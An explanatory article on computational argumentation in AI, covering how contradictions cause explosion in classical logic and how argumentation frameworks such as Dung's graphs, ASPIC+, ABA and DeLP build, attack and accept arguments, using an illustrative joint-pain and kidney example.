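# Argumentation for reasoning and explaining with contradictory knowledge in AI systems

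## Why contradictory knowledge stops a reasoning system, and what arguments add

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that deals with reasons for and against a conclusion. An argumentation program builds arguments from the information it holds, records which arguments count against which others, and works out which to accept. Researchers have applied it in fields such as medicine and law, where information often conflicts and a person has to answer for the decision. Philosophers and lawyers have studied argument for much longer than computer scientists have. *Computational Models of Argument* (Toni, Polberg and colleagues, 2022) dates the computational work to the 1980s.

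A knowledge base, the stored facts and rules from which a program draws conclusions, can easily come to contain contradictions. Suppose a program that advises doctors has one rule that patients with joint pain get an anti-inflammatory drug and another that patients with poor kidney function do not. For a patient with both conditions, the program can derive both "give the drug" and "do not give the drug". Logicians call a knowledge base inconsistent when both a statement and its denial follow from it. If the program reasons by classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, the inconsistency also affects conclusions that have nothing to do with this drug.

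### From one contradiction to every conclusion

Write G for "give this patient the drug" and Q for any sentence whatever, for instance "this patient needs surgery tonight". Three lines lead from the contradiction to Q:

1. The knowledge base yields both G and not-G.
2. G holds, so "G or Q" holds, because an "or" statement needs only one true half.
3. "G or Q" holds and so does not-G, which rules out the first half, so Q holds.

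The same lines prove any statement put in place of Q, including "this patient does not need surgery tonight". Logicians call this explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), in its 2026 revision, counts classical logic and most of the standard alternatives to it as explosive. William of Soissons found the derivation in the twelfth century. Nobody in antiquity seems to have accepted the principle, and it became orthodox only when logic became mathematical in the late nineteenth century.

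For a program that proves theorems from a large store of records, one bad entry, however obscure, is therefore enough to make every query come out true. Many rule-based programs avoid this because they only chain rules together and cannot add an arbitrary "or", as line 2 does. But they still derive both recommendations, and the logic gives no reason to prefer either.

Paraconsistent logics do not explode, because they block one of the lines. In LP, a system that Graham Priest published in 1979, a statement can be true, false or both. Let G be both and Q simply false. Then "G or Q" holds and not-G holds, yet Q does not, so line 3 fails and the contradiction does not spread to unrelated statements. One drawback is that the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q" also fails in LP, although logicians can restore it by adding a different kind of "if". The larger drawback for an adviser is that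 G and not-G both still hold, so the doctor who asked about the drug gets two opposite answers and no help in choosing between them.

### Where contradictions come from

Some contradictions are mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paraconsistent logic lists data-entry errors and the use of several sources as common causes. For example, merging two hospitals' databases can leave one patient with two blood groups. Two sensors on the same machine can give different temperatures, and two witnesses can place the same car in different streets. Guidelines can conflict even when nobody has made an error, because the panels that write the advice on joint pain and on kidneys each focus on their own subject.

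For *Abstract Argumentation for Hybrid Intelligence Scenarios*, Ho, de Boer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 26 projects in a Dutch research programme on systems in which people and machines work together. Of the 21 projects that responded, 14 had conflicting information in their scenarios. In one, software agents booked meetings for employees while other agents kept changing their calendars. In another, a health app had to advise a user who wanted to eat well in the long term but wanted fast food now. Ho and colleagues hypothesised that argumentation suits such cases, and they saw how to apply it in 10 of the 14. The other four relied on material such as images, numbers or search logs, or had no formal representation of their knowledge. Results from one programme can't establish how common conflicting information is in AI systems generally, but they show that several of its causes have nothing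 to do with bad data.

Rules with exceptions are the hardest source of contradiction to remove. In a 1949 talk, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that a claim can meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail because of some special circumstance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* argues, in discussing laws of nature, that writing every exception into a rule would make it unmanageably long, and that people know there are exceptions they have not yet met and may not be able to imagine. So people work with defeasible rules, such as "Patients with this pain are given this drug", which normally hold but which further information can override.

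When reasoning with defeasible rules, a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. For example, a doctor may change a prescription after reading a laboratory report.

### Why deleting one side is not enough

Deleting one side of a contradiction is usually the right fix for a typing error, but it has two problems as a general method. No algorithm can detect every logical falsehood, so some contradictions may stay hidden. Deletion can also remove useful rules that have exceptions. A conflict with the kidney rule in one patient does not make the joint pain rule false, and a program that deletes the joint pain rule will give worse advice to patients with healthy kidneys.

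Ho and colleagues object that the established methods for restoring consistency, in databases and in theories of belief change, do not show users what led to an answer. Their example is a question-answering system about historical figures whose sources give two death dates for the Dutch statesman Johan Rudolph Thorbecke, 14 October and 10 October 1860. (Both are wrong; Thorbecke died in June 1872.) A system that silently drops one record returns the other without indicating that the sources disagree. In their version, the user can ask why the answer was not 10 October, and the system points to the record with the other date and to the constraint that a person has only one date of death.

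That explanation is better than none, since the historian now knows there is something to check, but it explains little. The constraint is symmetrical, so the same words could equally be used to reject 14 October. Justifying a preference for one side requires more information than showing the conflict does, such as which source is more reliable.

### Explaining how and justifying why

In the 1970s, designers of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, had to decide what to show the user. MYCIN, one of the best known, identified bacteria from clinical findings and recommended drugs. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues revised from a 1977 paper, describes how a doctor could question it. In a sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program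 prints the rule it is trying to use. It has already established the organism's Gram stain, rod shape and tolerance of oxygen, so if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria.

If the doctor asks WHY a second time, the system moves up one level and shows the goal this finding would serve, which is to identify the organism. If the doctor asks HOW, the system moves down and shows what a finding is based on. For the oxygen tolerance, this is the rule that established it, and for the Gram stain, it is the doctor's own answer to question 11.

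MYCIN could do this because it kept a history tree. Each node stood for a goal and recorded which rules the program had tried, whether each had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed. An explanation is faithful when it reports the steps that actually produced the conclusion, so answers drawn from such a record are nearly faithful by construction. MYCIN's answers could still be wrong because the parts of the program that composed them did not read the code that ran the rules. They relied on descriptions of that code that the programmers had built in. If a programmer had changed the code without updating those parts, the program would have explained a process that no longer existed. An account that someone composes afterwards without looking at the record has no such link to the computation, even if it sounds convincing.

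Even a perfectly faithful explanation can leave out why a rule holds. The rule that MYCIN printed gives the doctor no reason why an infection from outside the hospital should point to that family of bacteria. William Clancey found how little such explanations helped learners when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach students from MYCIN's rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* traces the problem to the rules themselves, which condense models of disease into links between findings and hypotheses. Only those deeper models could justify the links, and MYCIN did not contain them.

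*Argumentation and explainable artificial intelligence* (Vassiliades, Bassiliades and Patkos, 2021) gives this distinction a name, using a list of aims for explanations adopted from research on case-based reasoning. Transparency means explaining how the system reached its answer, and justification means explaining why the answer is a good one. An explanation can be fully transparent without justifying the answer. For example, a program may accurately report that it recommended a drug because of a laboratory result, even though the result came from somebody else's blood.

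### From defeasible reasons to a graph of arguments

The idea that a justification has to withstand objections came from philosophy. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Stephen Toulmin built on Hart's observations about law. He distinguished the warrant, which justifies the step from evidence to claim, from the rebuttal, which describes circumstances in which the warrant does not apply. In epistemology, Roderick Chisholm made a similar point about perception. If something looks red to a person, they may presume it is red until they learn that all the light in the room is red.

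John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* starts from the observation that many familiar kinds of reasoning justify their conclusions without being deductively valid. Pollock developed a formal system for such reasoning. As Prakken and Horty describe it in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, an argument is a tree with premises at the leaves, a conclusion at the root, and reasons as the links between them. Some links are deductive and others are defeasible. Other arguments can defeat only the defeasible links, because nobody can rationally accept the premises of a valid deduction and deny its conclusion.

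Pollock had the idea in 1979 but didn't publish it until 1987. He later wrote, "Being ignorant of AI, I did not think anyone would be interested". But computer scientists had been struggling with exceptions since the 1960s, and by the early 1980s they had several rival logics for handling them, including Ray Reiter's default logic. In some of these logics, a knowledge base could have several sets of conclusions that contradicted one another, or no stable set. The link to medicine came from John Fox and his co-workers. Toni and colleagues credit a 1992 paper by Krause, Ambler and Fox with pointing out that argumentation could lead to principled decisions, in medical settings and in general.

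The field lacked a common account of when to accept an argument. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) observed that researchers had made good progress on how arguments are built but little on this question. He addressed it by ignoring what is inside an argument. He defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments plus a relation of attack between them, where an attack means only that one argument gives a reason against another. A framework can be drawn as a graph with arguments as points and attacks as arrows.

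Dung's guiding principle is the proverb that whoever has the last word laughs best, and he illustrates it with two people whose countries are at war. One says the other's government is blocking negotiations by refusing to recognise his own. The other replies that the refusal is mutual. The first then calls the other government a terrorist one, which would excuse his side's refusal. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker has won. His last point may be a bad argument, but nobody has answered it, and in Dung's framework an argument that nothing attacks is accepted. Whoever decides which arguments enter the graph therefore has considerable influence over which ones are accepted.

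Dung showed that Reiter's logic, Pollock's system and logic programming (a style of programming with logical rules) were all special cases of this scheme, differing only in the internal structure of their arguments. That result did much to make argumentation a mainstream topic in AI. Prakken and Horty think the scheme's simplicity has had a drawback, because later researchers who work only with the graph tend to neglect what Pollock knew about how people build arguments.

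A rule trace shows the user of an advisory system, such as a doctor, which rule led to a recommendation. Arguments also show what counted against the recommendation and how those objections were answered. This goes some way towards justifying the recommendation, but it does not supply the missing knowledge that Clancey described. If nobody has entered the reason why a drug harms weak kidneys, the system cannot produce that reason by arranging arguments.

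### A patient with joint pain

A small case makes the difference concrete. It is an illustration and not medical advice.

A patient has a painful joint. Patients with this pain normally get an anti-inflammatory drug, so there is an argument, A, for prescribing one. The patient has already tried paracetamol, a milder painkiller, and it failed. This fact, P, supports A because it rules out the easier alternative, and it attacks no argument.

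Then the laboratory reports poor kidney function. Anti-inflammatory drugs can make bad kidneys worse, so the doctor now has an argument, B, against prescribing them. Someone then finds a nurse's note in the file that the sample was mislabelled. If so, the blood came from another person and the result does not count. This is argument C, against B. It removes the evidence that the patient's kidneys are unhealthy, but gives no reason to think they are healthy.

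Finally, the doctor rereads the nurse's note and sees that it is about a different patient and is in the wrong file. This gives argument D, that the note does not count either. If the program had deleted the laboratory result when the note turned up, the doctor would now see a recommendation to prescribe with no objection to it, and the file would have no kidney result left to reconsider.

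## Turning contradictory knowledge into arguments and attacks

A program has to construct the arguments about the painful joint from stored facts and rules, so its designer must define what counts as an argument and when one argument attacks another. Dung's framework leaves both definitions open. The survey *Logic-Based Approaches to Formal Argumentation* treats three approaches to defining them as central: deductive argumentation, assumption-based argumentation and the ASPIC systems. Defeasible logic programming is a fourth approach, closer to an ordinary programming language. The four differ mainly in whether an argument can fail only in its premises or also in the steps from premises to conclusion.

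### Deductive arguments

Besnard and Hunter (2014), in *Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments*, define a deductive argument as a pair (Φ, α), where Φ is a set of premises and α is the claim. If the underlying logic is classical, the pair has to meet three conditions:

1. Φ is consistent.
2. Φ entails α, so the claim must be true if the premises are.
3. Φ is minimal, so no smaller part of it entails α.

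The premises "the patient has this pain" and "patients with this pain get the drug" form an argument for giving the drug. Adding the patient's blood group as a premise would break the third condition, since the claim follows without it. The first condition, that the premises are consistent, prevents explosion, in which a contradiction implies every claim. A program could derive an unrelated claim, such as that the patient needs surgery, from "give the drug" and "do not give the drug" only by using both as premises. The knowledge base is still inconsistent, but no argument can contain both statements.

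An argument attacks another if its claim contradicts the other's premises or, in some versions, the other's claim. In classical logic an attack can also target a combination of premises. Besnard and Hunter give the example of someone who calls a flight good because it is both cheap and luxurious. The counterargument that no flight is both doesn't specify which premise is false. They find classical logic well suited to analysing arguments people have already made, such as in a debate, because "or" and "not both" statements are common in ordinary language. For programs that must generate arguments, they also describe a much weaker logic that can only apply if-then rules forwards. Its results are easier to predict and its algorithms easier to write.

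The pair (Φ, α) contains the premises Φ and the claim α, but not a proof. There may be several ways to derive the claim from the premises, and the pair does not record which one the program used. A doctor who asks HOW the program reached the claim, as MYCIN's users could, would therefore see the premises but not the steps.

### Strict and defeasible rules in ASPIC+

The steps of a deductive argument are infallible, so a rule with exceptions needs an extra premise, such as "nothing about this case is abnormal", which other arguments can attack. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, set out an objection to this method. Classical logic lets us turn "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P", a step called contraposition. This step would turn "men usually have no beard" into "people with beards are usually not men", which is absurd because almost everyone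 with a beard is a man. Adding a premise about normality doesn't help, because contraposition works on the longer rule too.

Contraposition can also produce unreasonable arguments. Suppose someone observes a penguin, and the program assumes by default that birds are normal with respect to flying. Penguins are not normal in that respect, so classical logic yields an argument that the animal is not a penguin and the observation was misleading. A designer can suppress this argument by giving the observation priority, but critics see no general principle behind that choice.

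ASPIC+, which grew out of a European project that ran from 2004 to 2007, deals with exceptions by having two kinds of rule. A strict rule, written with →, guarantees its conclusion, while a defeasible rule is written with ⇒. There are also two kinds of premise: axioms, which no argument can attack, and ordinary premises, which are open to dispute. An argument is a tree, as in Pollock's system, and another argument can attack it in three ways:

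- **Undermining** attacks an ordinary premise.
- **Rebutting** attacks the conclusion of a defeasible rule, including one in the middle of the tree.
- **Undercutting** attacks a defeasible step itself, by giving a reason why the rule does not apply in this case.

Besnard and Hunter use "undercut" for an attack on premises, so the word's meaning depends on the author. No argument can attack a strict step or its conclusion, for the reason Pollock gave. Evidence against such a conclusion is therefore evidence against something earlier in the tree.

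The case of the painful joint needs five defeasible rules:

- d1: pain ⇒ drug
- d2: bad kidney result ⇒ weak kidneys
- d3: weak kidneys ⇒ not drug
- d4: note about a mislabelled sample ⇒ not d2
- d5: note concerns another patient ⇒ not d4

Here "not d2" means that rule d2 does not apply. Suppose that nobody disputes the four starting facts (the pain, the result on file, the note, and the fact that the note concerns someone else), so that they enter as axioms. The program can then build these arguments:

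| Argument | Steps | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | pain ⇒ drug | rebuts B |
| B | bad kidney result ⇒ weak kidneys ⇒ not drug | rebuts A |
| C | note about a mislabelled sample ⇒ not d2 | undercuts B |
| D | note concerns another patient ⇒ not d4 | undercuts C |

C attacks the first step of B, the inference from the blood test result to weak kidneys. A second blood test with a normal result would instead rebut B's intermediate conclusion that the kidneys are weak. If the designer had entered the pain as an ordinary premise, an examination that found no pain would undermine A. The failed paracetamol, P, becomes an argument with no arrows because ASPIC+ graphs contain only attacks.

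### Preferences between arguments

A and B attack each other, and nothing in the rules favours either. In ASPIC+, the designer can supply a preference ordering over arguments. A rebutting or undermining attack then succeeds, and is called a defeat, unless the attacked argument is strictly stronger at the point of conflict. If the kidney rule d3 has priority over the pain rule d1, and the program compares A and B by these two rules, then B defeats A but A no longer defeats B, so only the arrow from B to A remains.

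Undercutting attacks succeed regardless of preferences. This makes sense in the example, because a result from somebody else's blood is no reason to apply the kidney rule, however important that rule is.

Designers usually rank rules rather than whole arguments, so they need a way to derive a ranking of arguments from a ranking of rules. Modgil and Prakken describe two. The last-link principle compares the last defeasible rules in each argument, and the weakest-link principle compares all the uncertain elements. Their example is a professor who snores in a university library. A weak rule classes snoring as misbehaviour, a strong rule denies access to people who misbehave, and a rule of medium strength lets professors in. The professor has to leave under the last-link principle, because the rule denying access outranks the rule for professors, but can stay under the weakest-link principle,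 because the argument for exclusion depends on the weak rule about snoring.

Some researchers think the last link gives the better answer here, because the legal conflict is between the two rules about access. The weakest link seems better for a factual case with the same structure. Someone born in Scotland is probably Scottish, and Scottish people usually like whisky, but this person is a fitness lover, and fitness lovers usually don't. Doubt about whether the person is Scottish should weaken the whole argument that they like whisky.

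The medical example contains both kinds of rule. Rule d2 is an inference about a fact, while d1 and d3 are about treatment. Suppose the designer ranks d2 lowest and d3 highest. B then defeats A under the last-link principle, but A defeats B under the weakest-link principle because B depends on d2. The choice of principle is a technical setting that can reverse the outcome, so a clinician should be involved in making it.

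Preferences matter even more in purely classical systems. Modgil and Prakken note that, without preferences, the largest sets of arguments that such a system can accept together correspond to the largest consistent parts of the knowledge base, known as its repairs. Choosing between repairs then requires information from outside the logic, such as preferences.

### Assumption-based argumentation and defeasible logic programming

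Assumption-based argumentation (ABA) has only one kind of attack. *Assumption-Based Argumentation*, by Čyras, Fan and colleagues, defines arguments and attacks in terms of rules, assumptions and contraries. The contrary of an assumption is a statement that conflicts with it, and one argument attacks another if its conclusion is the contrary of an assumption the other argument uses.

A designer can put the joint pain case into ABA by giving each rule an assumption that the rule applies. The pain rule becomes "pain and n1 → drug", where n1 is an assumption whose contrary is "not drug". The kidney rule gets an assumption n3 whose contrary is "drug", so A and B again attack each other. The step from the result to the kidneys gets an assumption whose contrary is "the sample was mislabelled", which C now concludes. D attacks C in the same way, and the graph has the same shape as before.

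ABA comes with procedures that decide whether a claim is acceptable by simulating a dispute, in which an opponent attacks the assumptions behind the claim and a proponent has to counterattack. ABA suits designers who want a small theory with these procedures ready to use, but they have to translate priorities into further rules and assumptions. Modgil and Prakken regarded it as an open question whether every ASPIC+ system can be translated in this way. They see value in keeping rebuttals, undercuts and preferences explicit when the aim is to match how people argue. That favours ASPIC+ in law and medicine, where people already talk about rules, exceptions and priorities.

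Defeasible logic programming (DeLP), which Alejandro García and Guillermo Simari presented in 2004, also has strict rules, defeasible rules and preferences, but they did not design it to produce a graph of Dung's kind. To answer a query, a DeLP program looks for an argument for it, then for counterarguments, then for counterarguments to those, and arranges them in a tree. It evaluates the tree from the leaves upwards, and an argument is undefeated only if every argument directly against it is defeated. Before adding an argument, the program checks, among other things, that the argument is consistent with certain others in the tree. DeLP is more geared to computation than ASPIC+ and has a more restricted language. It is better suited to a program that has to answer one question at a time from simple rules than to an analyst who wants to see the whole graph.

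### The married bachelor

A designer who can write any rules can also write rules that interact badly. Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, found this problem in several published systems. In their example, John wears something that looks like a wedding ring, and he often goes out until late with his friends. The knowledge base has four rules:

- ring ⇒ married
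- late nights ⇒ bachelor
- married → has a wife
- bachelor → has no wife

The program builds an argument that John has a wife and another that he has none, and the two attack each other. But nothing attacks the arguments for "married" and "bachelor", because no rule leads to "not married" or "not bachelor". The program therefore accepts that John is married and that he is a bachelor, but accepts neither conclusion about a wife. A user who applies the two strict rules to this output gets a contradiction.

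Caminada and Amgoud proposed three requirements, which they called rationality postulates:

- **Direct consistency:** the accepted conclusions never include both a statement and its denial.
- **Closure:** if a strict rule leads from accepted conclusions to a further one, the program accepts that one too.
- **Indirect consistency:** applying the strict rules to the accepted conclusions never produces a contradiction.

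John's case meets the first requirement and fails the other two. Earlier designers handled some of these cases by widening the definition of conflict. In DeLP, two arguments conflict if the strict rules derive a contradiction from their conclusions. This definition handles John's case correctly, but Caminada and Amgoud constructed a case in which four conclusions together rule out a known fact but no two of them conflict, so DeLP accepts all four.

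Their solution has two parts. The first is to close the strict rules under contraposition, which here adds "has no wife → not married" and "has a wife → not bachelor". The ring now supports an argument that John is not a bachelor, and the late nights support one that he is not married. In the grounded extension, the most cautious set of accepted arguments, only the ring and the late nights remain. But John is still a married bachelor in one of the preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of compatible arguments that counter every attack on them. This is because the argument for "bachelor" can attack the argument for "not bachelor" in return, and the argument for "married" can do the same to the one for "not married", so together the two counter every attack on them.

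The second part removes these return attacks by restricting rebuttal to the conclusions of defeasible rules. "Not bachelor" comes from a strict rule, so the argument for "bachelor" can no longer rebut it. Caminada and Amgoud proved that the two changes together guarantee all three postulates for grounded extensions, preferred extensions and the wider class of complete extensions. Restricting rebuttal without adding the extra rules would make John's case worse, because both conclusions about a wife come from strict rules. Neither argument could attack the other, and the program would accept both that he has a wife and that he has none.

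ASPIC+ builds in the restriction on rebuttal, but the designer still has to close the strict rules by adding their contrapositives. In a medical version, one defeasible rule recommends ibuprofen for pain, and another forbids anti-inflammatories for patients with weak kidneys. A strict rule states that anyone who gets ibuprofen gets an anti-inflammatory. The designer gives the kidney rule priority. The argument for ibuprofen is then too weak to defeat the kidney argument, and the kidney argument cannot attack the conclusion that the patient gets an anti-inflammatory, because that conclusion comes from a strict rule. The program accepts both "give ibuprofen" and "do not give an anti-inflammatory". Adding the contrapositive, "no anti-inflammatory → no ibuprofen", fixes this because the kidney argument can then defeat the recommendation of ibuprofen. Modgil and Prakken showed that ASPIC+ satisfies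 the postulates if its strict rules are closed in this way, its axioms are consistent and its preference ordering meets some modest conditions, which the last-link and weakest-link orderings do.

Closing the rules need not make the rule set unmanageably large. For each condition in a strict rule, the designer adds one rule that swaps the condition with the conclusion and negates both. Two hundred strict rules with three conditions each produce at most 600 more. Adding every rule that follows in classical logic would be a mistake, because that includes rules that derive any statement from "p and not p". Two arguments that disagree about p could then combine to attack an argument on an unrelated subject, bringing explosion back in another form. Caminada found in *Collapse in Formal Argumentation Systems* that several existing systems let a conflict block unrelated arguments.

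In *Rethinking the Rationality Postulates for Argumentation-Based Inference*, Prakken uses the lottery paradox to argue that the postulates should not always hold. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one ticket will win. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet giving up any one of them seems arbitrary. Prakken proposes a variant of ASPIC+ that keeps direct consistency but only limited forms of the other two requirements. The objection is convincing for large collections of individually probable claims, but much less so for a treatment plan, which a doctor has to carry out as a whole.

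### Getting the arguments from experts

The postulates constrain how rules interact, but the rules themselves must come from elsewhere, such as argument schemes. An argument scheme is a template for a common kind of argument, together with critical questions that show where such an argument might fail. The philosopher Douglas Walton collected many of them. In his scheme for argument from position to know, a person who is in a position to know whether something is true asserts that it is, so presumably it is true. The three critical questions are whether the person is in a position to know, whether they made the assertion, and whether they are honest and reliable.

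Modgil and Prakken turn a scheme into a defeasible rule and treat its critical questions as pointers to counterarguments. The first two questions point to attacks on premises, and the third points to an undercutter. In their example, Bob testifies that he remembers seeing John in Holland Park, London, on the morning of a robbery there. The argument from his evidence goes from testimony to memory, from memory to perception, and from perception to fact. Jan testifies that he saw John in Amsterdam that morning. But Bob has since seen John's picture in newspaper reports, which may have distorted his memory, and Jan is a friend of John, who is a suspect. These facts undercut the two testimonies at different steps, and the program accepts neither.

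An interviewer can use the same questions to find exceptions early. A specialist who offers the rule "a bad kidney result means weak kidneys" may not think to mention mislabelled samples. Asking whether the result could have come from another patient brings up the exception behind argument C. The question alone is not an attack, and C enters the graph only when there is evidence for it, such as the nurse's note. Schemes can remind experts of exceptions they already know, but are less help with exceptions nobody has met. The same questions could also be used to check arguments written by language models.

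In *Relating the ANGELIC Methodology to ASPIC+*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon connect ASPIC+ to ANGELIC, an existing method for acquiring and organising expert knowledge, mainly in law. They work through an example from the ASPIC+ literature and provide a program that helps people prepare arguments. This shows that the two can be combined, but a worked example can't establish how many important exceptions ANGELIC would miss in practice.

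### Keeping the number of arguments down

In full classical logic, a single premise generates infinitely many arguments. "The patient has pain" entails "the patient has pain or fever", "the patient has pain or fever or a rash", and so on. Each of these claims forms a new argument with the same premise, and the minimality condition excludes none of them.

Most of these arguments are redundant, and a program can keep just one from each set of arguments that share the same attackers and targets. Besnard and Hunter apply this to a knowledge base with three formulas (a, b, and "not both a and b"), reducing the infinite graph to nine arguments.

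A single conflict can also produce many counterarguments. Suppose an argument has premises a, b and c, and the knowledge base also contains the statement that they cannot all be true. Besnard and Hunter list seven counterarguments, which deny one premise, a pair of premises or all three, and all seven express the same conflict. The one that denies all three, which they call the canonical undercut, can represent the rest. *Logical Argumentation* (Besnard and Hunter, 2008) builds its framework on canonical undercuts, treating them as the only counterarguments a program needs to consider.

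Simple if-then rules avoid the endless "or" statements, but the number of arguments can still grow quickly. If a recommendation depends on ten findings and the program can establish each finding in two ways, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, arguments for that recommendation.

A program that has to answer a particular question can generate only the arguments that bear on it, as Caminada and Amgoud point out. If the graph already exists, the program can start from the argument in question, collect its attackers, then their attackers, and so on, and ignore everything else without changing the result. It needs only C and D to settle whether the nurse's note counts, and A, B, C and D, but not P, to settle whether A stands.

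## Deciding which arguments to accept

Once a program has built the arguments about the painful joint and worked out which attack which, it can use this graph alone to decide which arguments to accept. A semantics is a rule for making this decision. Dung defined several, and they can give different answers for the same graph. For one version of the patient's case, a cautious semantics yields no recommendation, while a bolder one yields two opposite recommendations that are equally defensible.

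### Sets that can defend themselves

Dung evaluates arguments in sets, because whether an argument stands can depend on which others are there to help it. His definitions build on one another:

- **Conflict-free:** no argument in the set attacks another member or itself.
- **Defence:** a set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- **Admissible:** the set is conflict-free and defends all its members.
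- **Complete extension:** an admissible set that includes every argument it defends.
- **Grounded extension:** the smallest complete extension.
- **Preferred extension:** an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
- **Stable extension:** a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

An argument may defend itself. When A and B attack each other, {A} is admissible because A attacks B, its only attacker, and {B} is admissible for the same reason. Admissibility is therefore a weak standard, since two people with opposite views may both hold admissible sets, each with a reply to every objection in the graph.

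Dung proved that every admissible set is part of some preferred extension. The empty set is always admissible, so every graph has at least one preferred extension. However, a graph may have no stable extension. The simplest example is a graph whose only argument attacks itself. That argument cannot belong to a conflict-free set, and there is no other argument to attack it.

### Building the grounded extension

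A program can compute the grounded extension in three steps:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Add every argument that the accepted ones defend.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

In Dung's notation, F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends, and the program computes F(∅), F(F(∅)) and so on until the set stops growing. It never withdraws an argument, because a larger set still defends everything that a smaller one did. In a finite graph, it therefore stops after at most about as many rounds as there are arguments.

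In the patient's case, the result changes as information arrives. Argument P, that paracetamol failed, can be left out because it has no arrows and would belong to every extension.

At first there are only two arguments, the argument for the drug, A, and the kidney argument, B, and they attack each other. Since both are attacked, the procedure stops at once with the empty set. The preferred extensions are {A} and {B}. In Dung's example of this graph, one argument is that Richard Nixon was probably a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other is that he probably was not because he was a Republican.

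The nurse's note then adds C, which attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the program accepts it in the first round. C defends A by attacking B, so the program accepts A in the second round. It finds nothing more to accept in the third. The dispute between the two countries at war has the same graph, with the accusation of terrorism taking the place of C.

The doctor then finds that the note is about someone else. This adds argument D, which attacks C, and the program accepts D. D defends B against C but not against A, so the program does not accept B. It does not accept A either, because no accepted argument attacks B. The original conflict is unresolved again, and the laboratory result is still in the file.

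Finally, suppose the designer ranks B above A, which removes A's attack on B. B's only remaining attacker is C, which D attacks, so the program accepts D and then B, and recommends against the drug. Without D, the ranking would have made no difference, because C would still undercut B.

| Situation | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| A and B attack each other | empty | {A} and {B} |
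| C added, attacking B | {A, C} | {A, C} |
| D added, attacking C | {D} | {A, D} and {B, D} |
| B ranked above A | {B, D} | {B, D} |

### Getting one answer from several extensions

When a semantics gives several extensions, a program needs another rule to decide whether to accept a particular argument. Sceptical acceptance requires the argument to be in every extension, while credulous acceptance requires it to be in at least one. In the third row of the table, D is accepted sceptically under the preferred semantics, while A and B are accepted only credulously.

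Credulously accepted arguments can conflict with each other. A program that lists them all would tell the doctor both to give the drug and not to give it, which is the contradiction the graph was meant to handle. The program has to present each extension as a separate alternative.

The grounded extension can be more cautious than sceptical acceptance under the preferred semantics. Suppose B outranks A, so B attacks A but not the reverse. Suppose also that the file contains two contradictory notes about the blood sample. According to one, it came from the patient in bed 4, and according to the other, it came from the patient in bed 7. The arguments based on these notes attack each other, and both attack B. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. But each preferred extension contains A and one of the arguments based on the notes, so A is sceptically accepted.

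Whether the doctor should prescribe depends on whether one of the notes must be right, which this graph does not represent. If one must be, the kidney result belongs to someone else whichever note it is, and the objection to the drug fails. If the disagreement suggests that the ward's notes are unreliable, the result may be this patient's, and the empty grounded extension is the safer answer. A designer who thinks the notes may be unreliable should add an argument about their reliability.

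Under the stable semantics, sceptical acceptance accepts every argument when there is no stable extension, because there is no extension for an argument to be missing from. This is uncomfortably close to explosion, and it can happen often. In *ICCMA 2023*, Järvisalo, Lehtonen and Niskanen report on a competition for argumentation programs that used 329 test graphs. At least 101 had no stable extension, and these account for most of the 140 "yes" answers to whether an argument was in every stable extension. Dung nevertheless rejected the common opinion that a knowledge base without a stable extension must contain a bug. A program that uses this semantics should at least check that an extension exists before it reports an answer.

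### When "undecided" is the better answer

An argument is undecided under the grounded semantics if the grounded extension neither contains it nor attacks it. After D is added, both A and B are undecided. This is accurate, because nothing in the file settles whether the pain rule or the kidney rule should take priority, though a doctor may find it unhelpful. A program that reported only one preferred extension would hide that the opposite recommendation was just as defensible.

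A cautious answer is most useful when committing to a wrong one would do more harm than a delay and when more information is available. The joint pain case meets both conditions if a second blood test takes a day and the patient can bear the pain for that long. The graph also shows what information to seek, since a normal result would give a new reason against B.

In an emergency, doing nothing is also a decision, and an "undecided" result leaves the doctor with whatever happens by default. It may be better to show the preferred extensions as two consistent courses of action, with the objections to each. The choice also depends on the person's role. A defence lawyer may only need a position that can be defended against every objection, which credulous acceptance provides, whereas a judge deciding whether to convict needs much more than a defensible case for guilt.

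### How hard the questions are

A program can compute the grounded extension in polynomial time, which means that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the graph. Preferred extensions are harder, partly because there can be so many of them. Twenty unrelated disputes, each between two arguments that attack each other, produce 2²⁰ preferred extensions, or 1,048,576. A program can often answer a question without listing them all, but in the worst case the main questions are still hard. Järvisalo and colleagues give their complexity classes:

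| Question about an argument | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is it in the grounded extension? | polynomial time |
| Is it in some preferred extension? | NP-complete |
| Is it in some stable extension? | NP-complete |
| Is it in every stable extension? | coNP-complete |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

For an NP-complete question, a program can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes", but no known method finds such a proof quickly in every case. An admissible set that contains an argument proves that the argument is in some preferred extension, because, by Dung's theorem, every admissible set is part of a preferred extension. For a coNP-complete question, such as whether an argument is in every stable extension, a program can quickly check a proof of "no", which in this case is a stable extension without the argument.

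The last question in the table is even harder. The answer is "no" if some preferred extension lacks the argument, but checking that a set is a preferred extension means ruling out every larger admissible set, which is itself a hard problem.

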